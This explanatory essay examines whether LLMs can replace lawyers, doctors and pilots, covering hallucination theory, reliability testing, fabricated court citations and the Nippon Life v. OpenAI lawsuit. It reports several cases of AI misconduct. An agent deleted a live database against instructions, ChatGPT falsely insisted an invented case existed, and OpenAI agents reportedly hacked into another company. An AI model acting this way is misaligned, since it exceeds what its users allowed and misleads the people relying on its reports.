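# Can large language models be trusted to replace lawyers, doctors and pilots?

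## What it would mean to replace a professional, and the case for and against

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. A company first trains it on text to predict what comes next, then trains it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs, and people already use them for work that once needed a lawyer or a doctor, such as drafting a contract or making sense of a blood test. Law, medicine and commercial flying are licensed professions. The state or its agency decides who may practise, and practitioners answer for their work to a client, a court or the licensing body. Whether an LLM can replace a professional therefore depends partly on how well it does the work and partly on whether someone must still answer for the result. Aviation differs in that the automation that flies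 airliners today is conventional control software, not a language model.

### How a model can solve hard problems and still invent facts

Much of what a model learns in training follows patterns, such as grammar, arithmetic, the usual form of an indemnity clause, and the symptoms of a disease. Thousands of examples illustrate each pattern, and a model can apply it to a case that isn't in the training text. Other facts follow no pattern, such as a person's birthday, which can't be predicted from their name or career. A model has almost no basis for giving that date if it appeared in the training text only once or never.

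In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) used this observation to derive a lower bound on a model's errors. They proved that its rate of false output is roughly at least twice its error rate at the easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Models sort poorly when the facts are arbitrary, as birthdays are. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training, even if the text contains no errors. Such errors are usually called hallucinations, meaning content that a model presents as fact but that is false or has no source.

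Later training could in principle teach a model to answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the standard tests discourage this, because a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both earn nothing. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so developers who tune a model for its score end up tuning it to guess. In May 2025, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time.

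Legal argument follows patterns, but the volume and page number in a court citation are as arbitrary as a person's birthday, and lawyers have filed briefs citing cases that never existed. A search tool helps because the model can then copy the reference from a source, though Kalai and colleagues argue that their analysis also covers models with search. As a result, a professional may find sound analysis and an invented case in the same paragraph, stated with the same confidence.

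An AI agent is an LLM connected to tools such as a browser, a database or an email account. A program runs the model in a loop, carrying out each action the model outputs and feeding back the result until the task ends. An agent can file a document as well as write it, so its errors take effect directly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

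### Four arrangements that the word "replace" blurs

In the mildest arrangement, a doctor or patient describes a case to the model and then decides what to do with its advice.

In the next arrangement, drafting with sign-off, the model writes the brief or prescription, and a licensed human approves it and accepts legal responsibility before it takes effect. This can eliminate jobs without eliminating the professional's role, since a firm could cut most of its junior lawyers and still have a lawyer responsible for every filing.

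In a third arrangement, the model acts and a human later reviews every decision or a sample of them. This can catch a recurring fault, but too late for a patient who has already taken the wrong tablet. In a fourth, the model acts alone and a human looks at a case only when somebody complains. Both arrangements are unattended, meaning no human approves a decision before it takes effect. Utah has begun to test how far medicine can move toward unattended systems, with trials of AI systems that prescribe.

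Rabanser and colleagues argue that the more autonomy a system has, the more reliable it needs to be. Coding assistants spread widely despite frequent mistakes because a programmer checks the output first. They write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable on its own. This argument depends on the human really checking. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept machine output they should question, weakens that check. A lawyer who approves drafts without reading them is in practice letting the system act alone, while remaining liable for the result. Careful checking, however, uses up the time that the draft saved.

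### The two arguments

Hardly anyone objects to a model that advises. The dispute is over unattended systems, and the case against them has four premises:

1. The systems make errors.
2. Nobody answers for those errors. This is the accountability gap: a system causes harm, and no person or organisation can properly be made to answer for it.
3. The systems cannot explain their errors. An LLM is a black box, whose inputs and outputs anyone can see but whose internal reasons nobody can read off directly. When a user asks it for reasons it produces some, but they may not be a faithful explanation, one that reports what actually produced the answer.
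4. The professions agree that the systems are unfit to do the work alone.

The conclusion is that a licensed human should approve each decision.

Errors alone don't support this conclusion, because they would disqualify every human practitioner too. The argument also needs either a comparison of error rates or support from the other premises. Accountability depends on law and contract, so a legislature could remove that objection by making a system's operator liable for every case it handles, without any change in the software. Explanations matter largely because they help engineers find faults and prevent them from recurring, so their importance depends on whether engineers have other ways to do that. The agreement of the professions is testimony from people who know the work best and who would also lose income if the systems proved fit.

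The argument for replacement is based on outcomes. Human professionals make mistakes, many people go without one because of the price or the wait, and the systems perform well on tests. If a model does no more damage than the human it replaces, people are no worse off on balance, and where no professional was available, even a mediocre system may be a large improvement. The weakness in this argument is that a system with a high average score on test cases can still have rare and terrible failures on real ones.

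The two sides could agree on all the facts and still disagree about replacing professionals, because they disagree about whether accountability has any value beyond reducing harm. If its only purpose is to make practitioners careful and compensate the injured, strict testing and compulsory insurance might do the same job. But if an injured client is entitled to an answer from someone who made the decision, a lower error rate does not meet that obligation.

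### Capability and reliability

If one system passes the same fifty of a hundred tests every time, and another passes each test on half of its attempts, the two are equally capable as measured by average score. But an employer could safely use only the first, and only for the fifty tasks it always passes. Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference in consistency. They take the success rate p for each task over repeated runs, compute (2p − 1)², and average the results over all tasks. The first system scores 1 and the second scores 0.

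The study tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each model five times on each of the 165 general assistant tasks in the GAIA benchmark and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Accuracy rose a great deal over the two years, but overall reliability rose only a little. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning could still change the outcome. Serious rule violations did become rarer, and models' reported confidence came to match their average success more closely. On GAIA, however, that confidence became no better a guide to which answers were right and which were wrong. A clinic would need such a guide if it wanted to send only the doubtful cases to a doctor. Neither benchmark involves law or medicine, and developers have since replaced even the newest models tested, so the study's method is more useful than its scores for judging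 current systems.

The best-known measure of AI progress, from the nonprofit METR, tracks capability. METR gives AI agents tasks that skilled humans have also done, and uses the humans' time as the measure of difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a curve is then fitted to relate task length to the chance of success, and the "50% time horizon" is the length at which that chance is one half. The original plot showed the length of task that leading models could complete doubling every four months. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) updated these measurements, and according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the update found that growth on checkable tasks is still exponential. This progress is very fast, but a 50% horizon describes tasks on which the model fails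 half the time, so it is poor evidence about failures that happen once in a thousand cases.

The horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. For GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, it was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and, as the forum user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, 25 minutes at 80%. Extending the same curve to 99% gives roughly half a minute, but there is little reason to trust that figure. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could overwhelm the result. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, the time taken hardly predicts how difficult the task is for AI. The curve is therefore least reliable in the range that the 99% estimate depends on. METR does expect horizons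 at high reliability to lengthen at a similar pace to the published ones.

METR's tasks also differ from professional work, since most are software problems with answers that a program can check. Agents do worse on messier work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that agents finish 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Tasks that require judgement are harder still. In METR's November update, one task asked models to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, though some newer models had moved from clearly below the bar to borderline above it within a year. Much of a lawyer's or doctor's work is more like this task than like a coding problem.

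### What a clean record proves

If averages are the wrong evidence, the natural remedy is to run the system on many cases and count the grave failures. Suppose there are none. Let p be the true chance of failure in each case, and let the cases be independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n cases is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that the clean record leaves plausible, set that chance to 5%:

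(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if there are no failures in n cases, we can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/n.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies it to safety tests of language models. A test of 520 prompts with no harmful output is still consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, a test of that size finds no failures 59% of the time. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a failure, and demonstrating the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take three billion hours without one.

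Even these numbers are optimistic, because they assume that the test cases are independent and resemble real ones. METR found that on tasks near GPT-5's time horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running one case a thousand times is therefore no substitute for running a thousand different cases. When the developer updates the model, the old record becomes evidence about a system that is no longer in use.

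### Comparing the harms

How low a failure rate has to be depends on what the system replaces. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of failures as the number of queries times the chance of failure in each. Multiplying by the average severity of a failure turns this into expected harm:

expected harm = number of cases × error rate × average severity

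The table applies the formula to 10,000 people with the same kind of problem. All its numbers are invented, and severity is in arbitrary units.

| Who handles the case | Error rate | Average severity | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human professional | 3% | 10 | 3,000 |
| AI, everyday errors | 2% | 12 | 2,400 |
| AI, rare grave errors | 0.1% | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Nobody (harm from going without) | 20% | 10 | 20,000 |

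The AI does better than the human when only everyday errors are counted. Adding the grave errors brings its total to 12,400, about four times the human figure, although it still errs less often. It remains clearly better than no service at all. The same system would therefore harm people who now see a professional and help people who see nobody, so it matters who ends up using it. An insurer that pays for the AI might stop paying for the human, and the comparison with no service would then no longer apply to its customers.

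The table also determines how much testing each use would need. To match the human, the AI could add at most 600 units of grave harm to its everyday total, or one grave error in about 16,700 cases. By the rule of three, showing that would take about 50,000 cases without a grave error. To match having no service, the AI could make one grave error in about 570 cases, which would take only 1,700 cases without a grave error to show.

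## Invented citations in court filings

Courts keep an unusually good record of what happens when professionals rely on LLMs. Lawyers cite earlier decisions to support their arguments, and anyone with access to a legal database can look those decisions up. When a judge discovers that a cited decision does not exist, the judge's order often explains how the citation got into the brief.

### Mata v. Avianca

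In February 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in a New York state court, alleging that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador. Avianca moved the case to federal court and asked the judge to dismiss it, arguing that Mata had missed the two-year deadline set by the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs such claims. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, hoped to save the claim with bankruptcy law. A bankruptcy filing pauses lawsuits against the bankrupt company, and he wanted cases holding that it also pauses the treaty's two-year limit.

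In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, the judge, Castel (2023), reconstructed what happened next from the lawyers' testimony. Schwartz practised in state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave him limited access to federal cases. So he tried ChatGPT, which he had never used before and thought was a kind of "super search engine". He first told it to argue that bankruptcy pauses the deadline for suing, and got an argument that cited no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases, and ChatGPT generated them. One, Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, listed three real judges as its panel and had a docket number and page reference that belong to other cases.

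Schwartz could not appear in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief under penalty of perjury and filed it on March 1, 2023. LoDuca had read it for style and grammar but had not looked up any of the cases, because he had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and trusted him.

Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the decisions. LoDuca forwarded their reply to Schwartz without reading it, and neither man withdrew the brief. The judge could not find the decisions either, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca and Schwartz filed excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. Varghese begins as a claim over one man's death and becomes another man's complaint about an overbooked flight, and a second invented decision cites itself as precedent. Schwartz had already tried to look up Varghese and failed. He testified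 that he had assumed such cases might be unpublished or hard to get, since it had not occurred to him that ChatGPT could make one up. When he eventually asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was real, it replied that the case "does indeed exist".

The lawyers first admitted the truth on May 25, three weeks after the judge had ordered LoDuca to show why he should not be penalized. The next day the judge extended that order to Schwartz and the firm. In June he fined both lawyers and the firm $5,000 and made them write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. Because he was acting on his own initiative, he had to find bad faith, and he found it largely in what they did after the first warning. He wrote that the record would look quite different if they had admitted the truth in March or April. Above the Law's *ChatGPT Lawyers Get Slap On The Wrist From Court* (2023) adds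 that he did not refer them for professional discipline and that he dismissed Mata's lawsuit.

ChatGPT's use in Mata was nominally supervised, since one lawyer wrote the prompts and another, LoDuca, approved the result. The case shows that a lawyer's signature is no safeguard unless the signer reads the sources. LoDuca thought he was relying on a colleague's work, not a machine's. But Mata is poor evidence about what an LLM would do with no lawyer involved. ChatGPT generated the citations without looking anything up, whereas a system built to file briefs unattended could search for every case and stop if one was missing. Avianca's lawyers caught the problem, and they stood to gain from finding a flaw. Most lawsuits have an opponent with that motive, but a patient given the wrong prescription has nobody comparable to catch the error.

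### Counting the cases

Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist who teaches in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions involving AI hallucinations, *AI Hallucination Cases*. He started it in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were really an issue. A case normally qualifies only if a court, not just an opponent, has found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. He had identified 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). When he began, new cases appeared two or three times a month. By May 2026, there were about five a day (Fortune, 2026).

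The database held 1,058 American cases at the start of June 2026. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) attributes about 60% of them to people representing themselves and about 40% to lawyers. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that more than 800 cases across all countries now involve licensed lawyers.

The list omits every invented citation that nobody caught, and every one that a judge caught but did not write about. It also covers the United States better than other countries, because American court records are easier to obtain. Even so, Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think "there are that many cases, all things considered". Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) made a similar point in January, when the list was much shorter. It argued that even with the undetected cases added,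 the number would probably be small compared with all American litigation. That seems right, but most of that litigation may not have involved AI. Nobody knows what share of AI-drafted filings contain an invented citation, which is the figure needed to judge the tools.

The trend is also disputed. In February 2026, the chief judge of a federal appeals court said in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* that the problem was getting worse (Elrod, 2026). Charlotin's quarterly count has since fallen from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools.

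Some of this decline comes from delay in finding cases. The four figures add up to 1,390, so if they cover the whole database, 944 of its 2,334 cases date from before 2026. In January, Social Science Space gave the total as only 719, so at least 225 of those older decisions must have been added later, an increase of nearly a third. The third quarter would need just 86 late additions to match the first quarter's present count. Delay explains the latest drop less easily. The count of 117 by November 23 is a pace of about 200 for the full quarter, little more than half the third quarter's count, although the most recent weeks also have the most cases still to find.

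Meanwhile, people are using AI more to draft court filings. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes a study of four American state courts that found almost no trace of AI drafting in 2022. By 2026, over a third of the Santa Clara County complaints the researchers examined showed signs of it. The exact share is uncertain, because one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints depending on its settings. The researchers corrected for this by calibrating their detectors on filings from Charlotin's database, whose invented citations had already shown that AI was used.

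If AI use is rising while the number of recorded invented citations falls, the rate per AI-assisted filing is probably falling even faster, which supports the view that the models have improved. The comparison is loose because a complaint, which opens a lawsuit, usually cites fewer cases than a brief. The recorded number would also fall if the errors had become harder for judges to notice.

### Why searching real documents leaves errors behind

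Legal research tools use retrieval to reduce invented citations. They search a collection of statutes and decisions for passages that match the question, put those passages into the model's prompt, and instruct the model to answer from them.

*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) suggests how much it helps to give a model the relevant law. A law graduate checked the statutes and precedents that three models cited in exam answers. When the prompt included the relevant law as well as sample answers, the share of false references fell from 18% to 5% for Claude 3 Opus, from 31% to 23% for OpenAI's o3, and only from about 12% to 10% for GPT-4o. Developers have since replaced all three models, but the pattern agrees with tests of commercial products. In 2025, Varun Magesh and colleagues published error rates of 17% to 33% for leading legal research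 tools with retrieval, according to UNC Law Library. The makers included LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, according to *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026). Those rates also come from an earlier generation of models.

A search can return passages on the right topic that don't contain the answer, or documents that conflict, and the model may still write a confident reply. *SoK* (2026), a survey of retrieval systems, adds that a model can overlook a fact in the middle of a long prompt. When an agent searches repeatedly, a false claim from an early step can become the basis for the next search. The documents being searched may also contain errors. Castel attached the invented Varghese opinion to his order as a warning, and Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, both initially added its text, including links to more invented cases. UNC Law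 Library reports that they removed it within days.

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) reports the most detailed recent test. It analyses answers from eight systems, which combined two search methods with four models, to 317 questions on EU data protection law and Luxembourg's civil code. The researchers split each answer into separate factual claims and counted the answer as faulty if the evidence contradicted or failed to support at least one of them. The best system, GPT-5 with keyword search, gave faulty answers to 8% of the civil code questions and 20% of the data protection questions. The worst systems, built on a small model from Meta, gave faulty answers close to half the time. When GPT-5 instead used a search that matches passages by meaning, its rate of faulty answers on data protection rose to 36%.

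Long answers make the problem worse. With keyword search, only 1.5% of GPT-5's individual claims about data protection were faulty, but its average answer contained about 18 claims. If the faults were independent, the chance of at least one in such an answer would be

1 − (1 − 0.015)¹⁸ ≈ 24%

which is close to the 20% that Das and colleagues observed. A lawyer who finds nine claims in ten correct, or even 98 in 100, still has to check the whole page.

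On another set of questions, written by legal experts, the models hallucinated at high rates when a question rested on a false assumption. Schwartz's prompts also rested on an assumption, that federal courts had already ruled his way. GPT-5 was the newest model in the study, and current models may do better.

### Subtler errors

Several judges and commentators think that fake cases are giving way to errors that are harder to spot. Elrod wrote that hallucinations are now often false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases. A lawyer had filed the brief before her to defend a colleague whom a lower court had punished for failing to investigate a claim before suing. The brief contained 16 invented quotations and said that a 1983 decision had reversed a penalty that it had actually upheld. The cases were real, so looking up their names would not have exposed the errors. Calvert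 (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, makes the same complaint about false quotations, and the legal writer Bryan Garner calls Mata the easy case in retrospect.

Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* lists five kinds of citation error. A database lookup can detect a case that doesn't exist or a citation that leads to a different case than the one named. Detecting the other three errors, which are a wrong page number, an altered quotation and a real case that doesn't support the point, requires reading the decision. Software can compare a quotation with the original word for word, but deciding whether the decision supports an argument takes legal judgement, even when the quotation is accurate. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests of legal AI should measure whether an authority supports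 the claim in the right jurisdiction, on the right date and at the right stage of the case.

Some errors involve no false statement. Hicks describes a 2026 test by Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client did not need to give up. They also dropped strong arguments from earlier filings and relied on decisions that courts had since set aside. An opponent who would expose a fake case has no reason to point out an unnecessary concession, so this kind of error would almost never reach Charlotin's database.

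It is less certain that subtler errors are *replacing* fake cases. Misreadings were there from the start. Castel noted that even the real authorities in Mata's brief, with one full exception and one partial one, did not support the points the lawyers cited them for. He devoted most of his order to the fakes because they were so startling. As fakes become rarer, misreadings stand out more, whether or not there are more of them. Lawyers also misread cases before chatbots, and nobody can tell how much AI has added without a count of how often they did.

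### What the signature does

Under Rule 11 of the American federal courts, anyone who signs, files or later argues from a document certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, its legal claims have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. The duty is the same whether a junior colleague or a chatbot produced the draft, and Castel wrote that there is nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool for assistance. Elrod's court considered requiring filers to certify that a human had checked any AI-generated text, but decided against it because existing rules already required accuracy. UNC Law Library reports that Florida's supreme court did change its rules, in May 2026, to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate.

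Penalties depend heavily on how the lawyer reacts. In August 2026 the federal judge Choe-Groves (2026) did not sanction a lawyer who acknowledged how serious the mistake was, and contrasted this with the silence in Mata. The lawyer in Elrod's case gave evasive answers and had to pay $2,500. Another appeals court ordered a lawyer who had cited several nonexistent cases to pay $1,000 and sent its order to the disciplinary authorities, as Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026) reported. In Ohio a judge held two lawyers in contempt, fined them $7,500 and referred them for discipline, according to Mealey's *Judge Says AI Conduct Led To 'Most Egregious' Rule Violations Ever Seen* (2026). A judge in Massachusetts barred a lawyer from representing his clients any further and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, as Law360's *AI Mishap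 Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes.

These sums may be too small to change much, and a firm's internal rules don't guarantee that anyone reads the cases. In Leiske v. Kidd (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2026), a lawyer told the court that he had used AI to revise a brief and had not verified the citations. He then filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks from false statements of law but kept the statements. *Chancery Addresses AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (Delaware Litigation, 2026) reports that he insisted the authorities were real and supported his arguments. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and that the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. In November the court ordered him to pay $2,500 himself and did not penalize the firm.

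Judges make these mistakes too. Stanford HAI points to a case that moved to a different judge after the first judge's ruling turned out to contain AI-generated errors. Rule 11 applies to those who present papers to a court, so it doesn't cover the judge who writes the decision. The losing party has to notice the error and appeal or ask for a correction. An invented precedent in a ruling can also do more damage than one in a brief, because other courts may follow it.

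Rule 11 applies to people who represent themselves. In June 2023, a week before the order in Mata, a court in Maine dismissed a self-represented person's complaint over invented cases and ordered payment of the other side's costs, according to Charlotin. But Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found that New York's state judges were not imposing big fines on self-represented litigants. Many such litigants use a chatbot because they can't get a lawyer, and they may have no way to tell whether a real decision supports the chatbot's argument. Their signature identifies whom the court can punish but does little to make the filing accurate. If a company let a system file briefs with no human signatory, then before punishing anyone, a court would have to decide whether the client, the company or the model's developer had presented the document.

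## A lawsuit run with ChatGPT instead of a lawyer

In March 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America, which sells disability cover to employers, sued OpenAI in a federal court in Chicago over legal help that ChatGPT had allegedly given Graciela Dela Torre, the insurer's opponent in court. Dela Torre had signed her own court papers, so the judge knew she was responsible for them, but Nippon wanted OpenAI held responsible as well. Nippon's suit against OpenAI is among the first to accuse an AI company of practising law without a licence.

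### The settlement and the filings

Dela Torre worked for a freight company whose staff Nippon insured. According to its complaint (Nippon Life, 2026), the insurer approved her disability claim for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow in August 2019, then stopped paying in November 2021 because it judged she was no longer disabled under the policy. She sued, and they settled in January 2024. Nippon paid her a sum, she gave up every claim connected with the policy, and the court dismissed the case "with prejudice", meaning she could not bring it again.

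A year later, she wrote to her lawyer that the settlement might be based on errors and missing documents, and that she wanted to challenge it. He replied that there were no such errors, that she had signed a release and that the case could not be reopened. According to the complaint, she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being gaslighted. ChatGPT allegedly answered that he had dismissed her perspective and was manipulating her emotionally. She fired her lawyers and asked ChatGPT how to undo the settlement.

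The motion that ChatGPT allegedly drafted relied on Rule 60(b) of the federal court rules, a real rule that lets a judge reopen a finished case on a few grounds, including new evidence and fraud or misconduct by the opposing party. The motion argued that her own former lawyer had pressed her to sign a blank signature page, and that she had learned some of the terms only when she later received the agreement. A complaint about one's own lawyer does not fit the ground of misconduct by an opponent. In February 2025 the court refused to reopen the case, writing that her second thoughts about the agreement were "not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit".

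By then she had started a second lawsuit against two other companies, and in March she added Nippon to it. The complaint lists 21 further motions, a subpoena and eight notices in the old case. In the new case, it lists 44 motions and similar papers, plus 14 requests that the judge accept some fact without proof. Even allowing for a small overlap, that is nearly 90 filings in about 14 months. One demanded medical proof that Nippon's lawyer had been injured in an accident, after the judge had given him extra time to recover.

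The court found the settlement valid and refused to reopen the case, but other parts of this story are only allegations. Nippon alleges that ChatGPT wrote the filings, based on their style, on "scales of justice" icons that also appear in ChatGPT's answers, and on Dela Torre's own description of ChatGPT as a tool for people like her. The conversation about gaslighting is also an allegation, and *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* (Bayles, 2026) reports that it is unclear whether Nippon ever obtained her chat history. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* says courts found that her motions served no legitimate legal purpose, but in the complaint that is Nippon's own description of them.

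One of Nippon's allegations is partly wrong. Dela Torre cited Carr v. Gateway as a 2013 federal decision in which a judge refused to send a dispute over employee benefits to arbitration. Nippon's lawyers found other cases at that reference and wrote that the decision had never happened. Bayles points out that the Supreme Court of Illinois did decide a case of that name in 2011 and refused to make the parties arbitrate, though the dispute was about consumer protection. A lawyer who searched only for the reference would conclude, as Nippon's did, that the case did not exist.

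### The claims against OpenAI

Nippon's first claim is tortious interference with a contract, which means knowingly and unjustifiably leading someone to break an agreement with somebody else. The second is abuse of process, which means using court procedure for a purpose it was not designed for. Nippon says Dela Torre's purpose was revenge and that OpenAI aided her. The third is practising law without a licence. Nippon wants $300,000 for the cost of dealing with the filings, $10 million in punitive damages, and a permanent order barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois. National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026) notes that Nippon did not make Dela Torre a defendant.

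The first claim depends on what OpenAI knew and intended. Nippon says in its complaint that ChatGPT was "aware" of the settlement because Dela Torre had described it, but the defendant is a company, and its employees may not have read the conversation. Nippon would also find it hard to show that ChatGPT led her to break the agreement, since by its own account she told her lawyer she wanted to reopen the case before she consulted ChatGPT. Nippon has a stronger argument that someone with no legal training and painful hands could not have kept filing at that rate without ChatGPT, which seems likely if ChatGPT did write the papers.

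In May 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit. It argued that ChatGPT has no legal expertise to apply because it is not a person, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. OpenAI said that Dela Torre had a right to represent herself and to use a tool to do so, and that the judge in her cases was responsible for deciding whether her arguments were any good. It added that users agree not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice.

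Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, accuses OpenAI of taking inconsistent positions in the same motion, which praises ChatGPT for widening access to justice and describes it as a predictor of words that cannot know or intend anything. The two positions are compatible, because a tool can be useful without knowing anything, as a book of legal forms is. They are harder to reconcile for a system that allegedly assessed a particular lawyer's letter and then drafted a motion for the person who had received it.

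Nippon replied by shifting the focus from ChatGPT to OpenAI, arguing that a maker is responsible for its tool, that OpenAI showed its intent in the way it trained the model, and that it learned of the settlement by monitoring chats. Nippon later pointed the court to OpenAI's report on an incident in which a group of AI agents hacked into another company. OpenAI had called those agents "hyperfocused" on their goal, which Nippon says contradicts OpenAI's account of ChatGPT as a mere predictor of words. The report suggests that OpenAI finds it natural to describe its models in terms of goals, but it is weak evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted Dela Torre to break her settlement.

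The court had scheduled a hearing for June 30, according to the Miami Herald editorial *All rise! ChatGPT stands accused of practicing law without a license*. The case was still pending on October 9, when Kalish's analysis appeared.

### Practising law or publishing information

Every American state restricts legal practice to licensed lawyers. Pierga (2026) writes in *GPT, Esquire* that these laws are meant to protect the public from incompetent advice and preserve the integrity of the legal system. People may still represent themselves, but they can't have an unlicensed friend do it for them. Kalish thinks the case would be easy to decide if a friend had given Dela Torre the same help.

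Illinois has two such laws. The Attorney Act, which dates from the mid-1800s, forbids any unlicensed person to practise law. The Corporation Practice of Law Prohibition Act of 1917 forbids companies to provide legal services to customers. Kalish calls the 1917 law the obvious fit, but Nippon relied only on the older one. Under the 1917 law, the main question would have been whether OpenAI, a company, was supplying legal services, and it would hardly have mattered whether ChatGPT is a person or knows anything. Under the older law, OpenAI can argue that no "person" practised law. That argument may fail, because courts often read "person" in a statute to include a company. But if OpenAI wins on this point, the ruling would give little guidance on how the 1917 law applies to chatbots.

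Nippon is also an unusual party to invoke a licensing law. In 1841 the Illinois Supreme Court said the licence protected litigants against the "mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". Dela Torre, not Nippon, took ChatGPT's advice, and she is not complaining about it. In a court filing that Bayles quotes, she objected that Nippon's claim "targets a tool specifically designed to help individuals like me". Nippon can still argue that these laws also protect the courts, which had to deal with all those papers too.

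The harder question is whether ChatGPT did something that needs a licence. Anyone may publish a guide to contract law or a book of blank forms. But Illinois defines legal practice broadly, and includes preparing court papers and giving clients legal advice, even if the adviser never enters a courtroom. Every reader of a guide gets the same text and has to work out how it applies to their own case. If the allegations are true, ChatGPT worked that out for Dela Torre. Pierga concludes that a human who did the same would probably have been practising law.

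The closest precedent that Bayles discusses is Janson v. LegalZoom, about a website that turned customers' answers into legal documents. A federal court in Missouri let customers proceed with a claim that this was unauthorised practice of law. The judge wrote that using a computer program in place of pen and paper "does not change the essence of the transaction". But LegalZoom had employees without law licences who reviewed the documents and could be said to have practised law, whereas the only candidate with ChatGPT is the company that built and runs it.

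A broad ruling for Nippon could apply to every general-purpose chatbot, because they all answer questions about users' own legal problems. OpenAI has already changed its terms. According to Nippon's complaint, the change came on October 29, 2025, after many of Dela Torre's filings, and bars users from seeking tailored legal advice from ChatGPT. ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* reports that the policy makes an exception when a licensed professional is involved. In principle, ChatGPT can then draft and the professional can sign off, but the user has to find the professional, and many people consult ChatGPT because they can't find one.

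### Licensing the firm, policing the advertisement

In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses an LLM to help small businesses recover unpaid debts, from the first reminder letter through the small claims court. By licensing a firm, the regulator avoided the question of whether software can practise law. Clients approve each step before the system takes it. The system may not propose case law, which rules out the kind of error recorded in Charlotin's database. Named solicitors answer to the regulator for the firm's work, and the firm must carry insurance like any other law firm.

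Garfield shows that a legal system can hold someone accountable for an LLM's work without settling what the LLM knows or intends. If a claim is botched, the client can complain about the solicitors, and there is an insurer to pay. The solicitors are accountable whether or not they read a particular letter, so the arrangement could in principle continue with very little human checking. But Garfield handles only debt claims, most of which are similar and involve small sums. That makes them a much easier test than a disability case with a disputed settlement.

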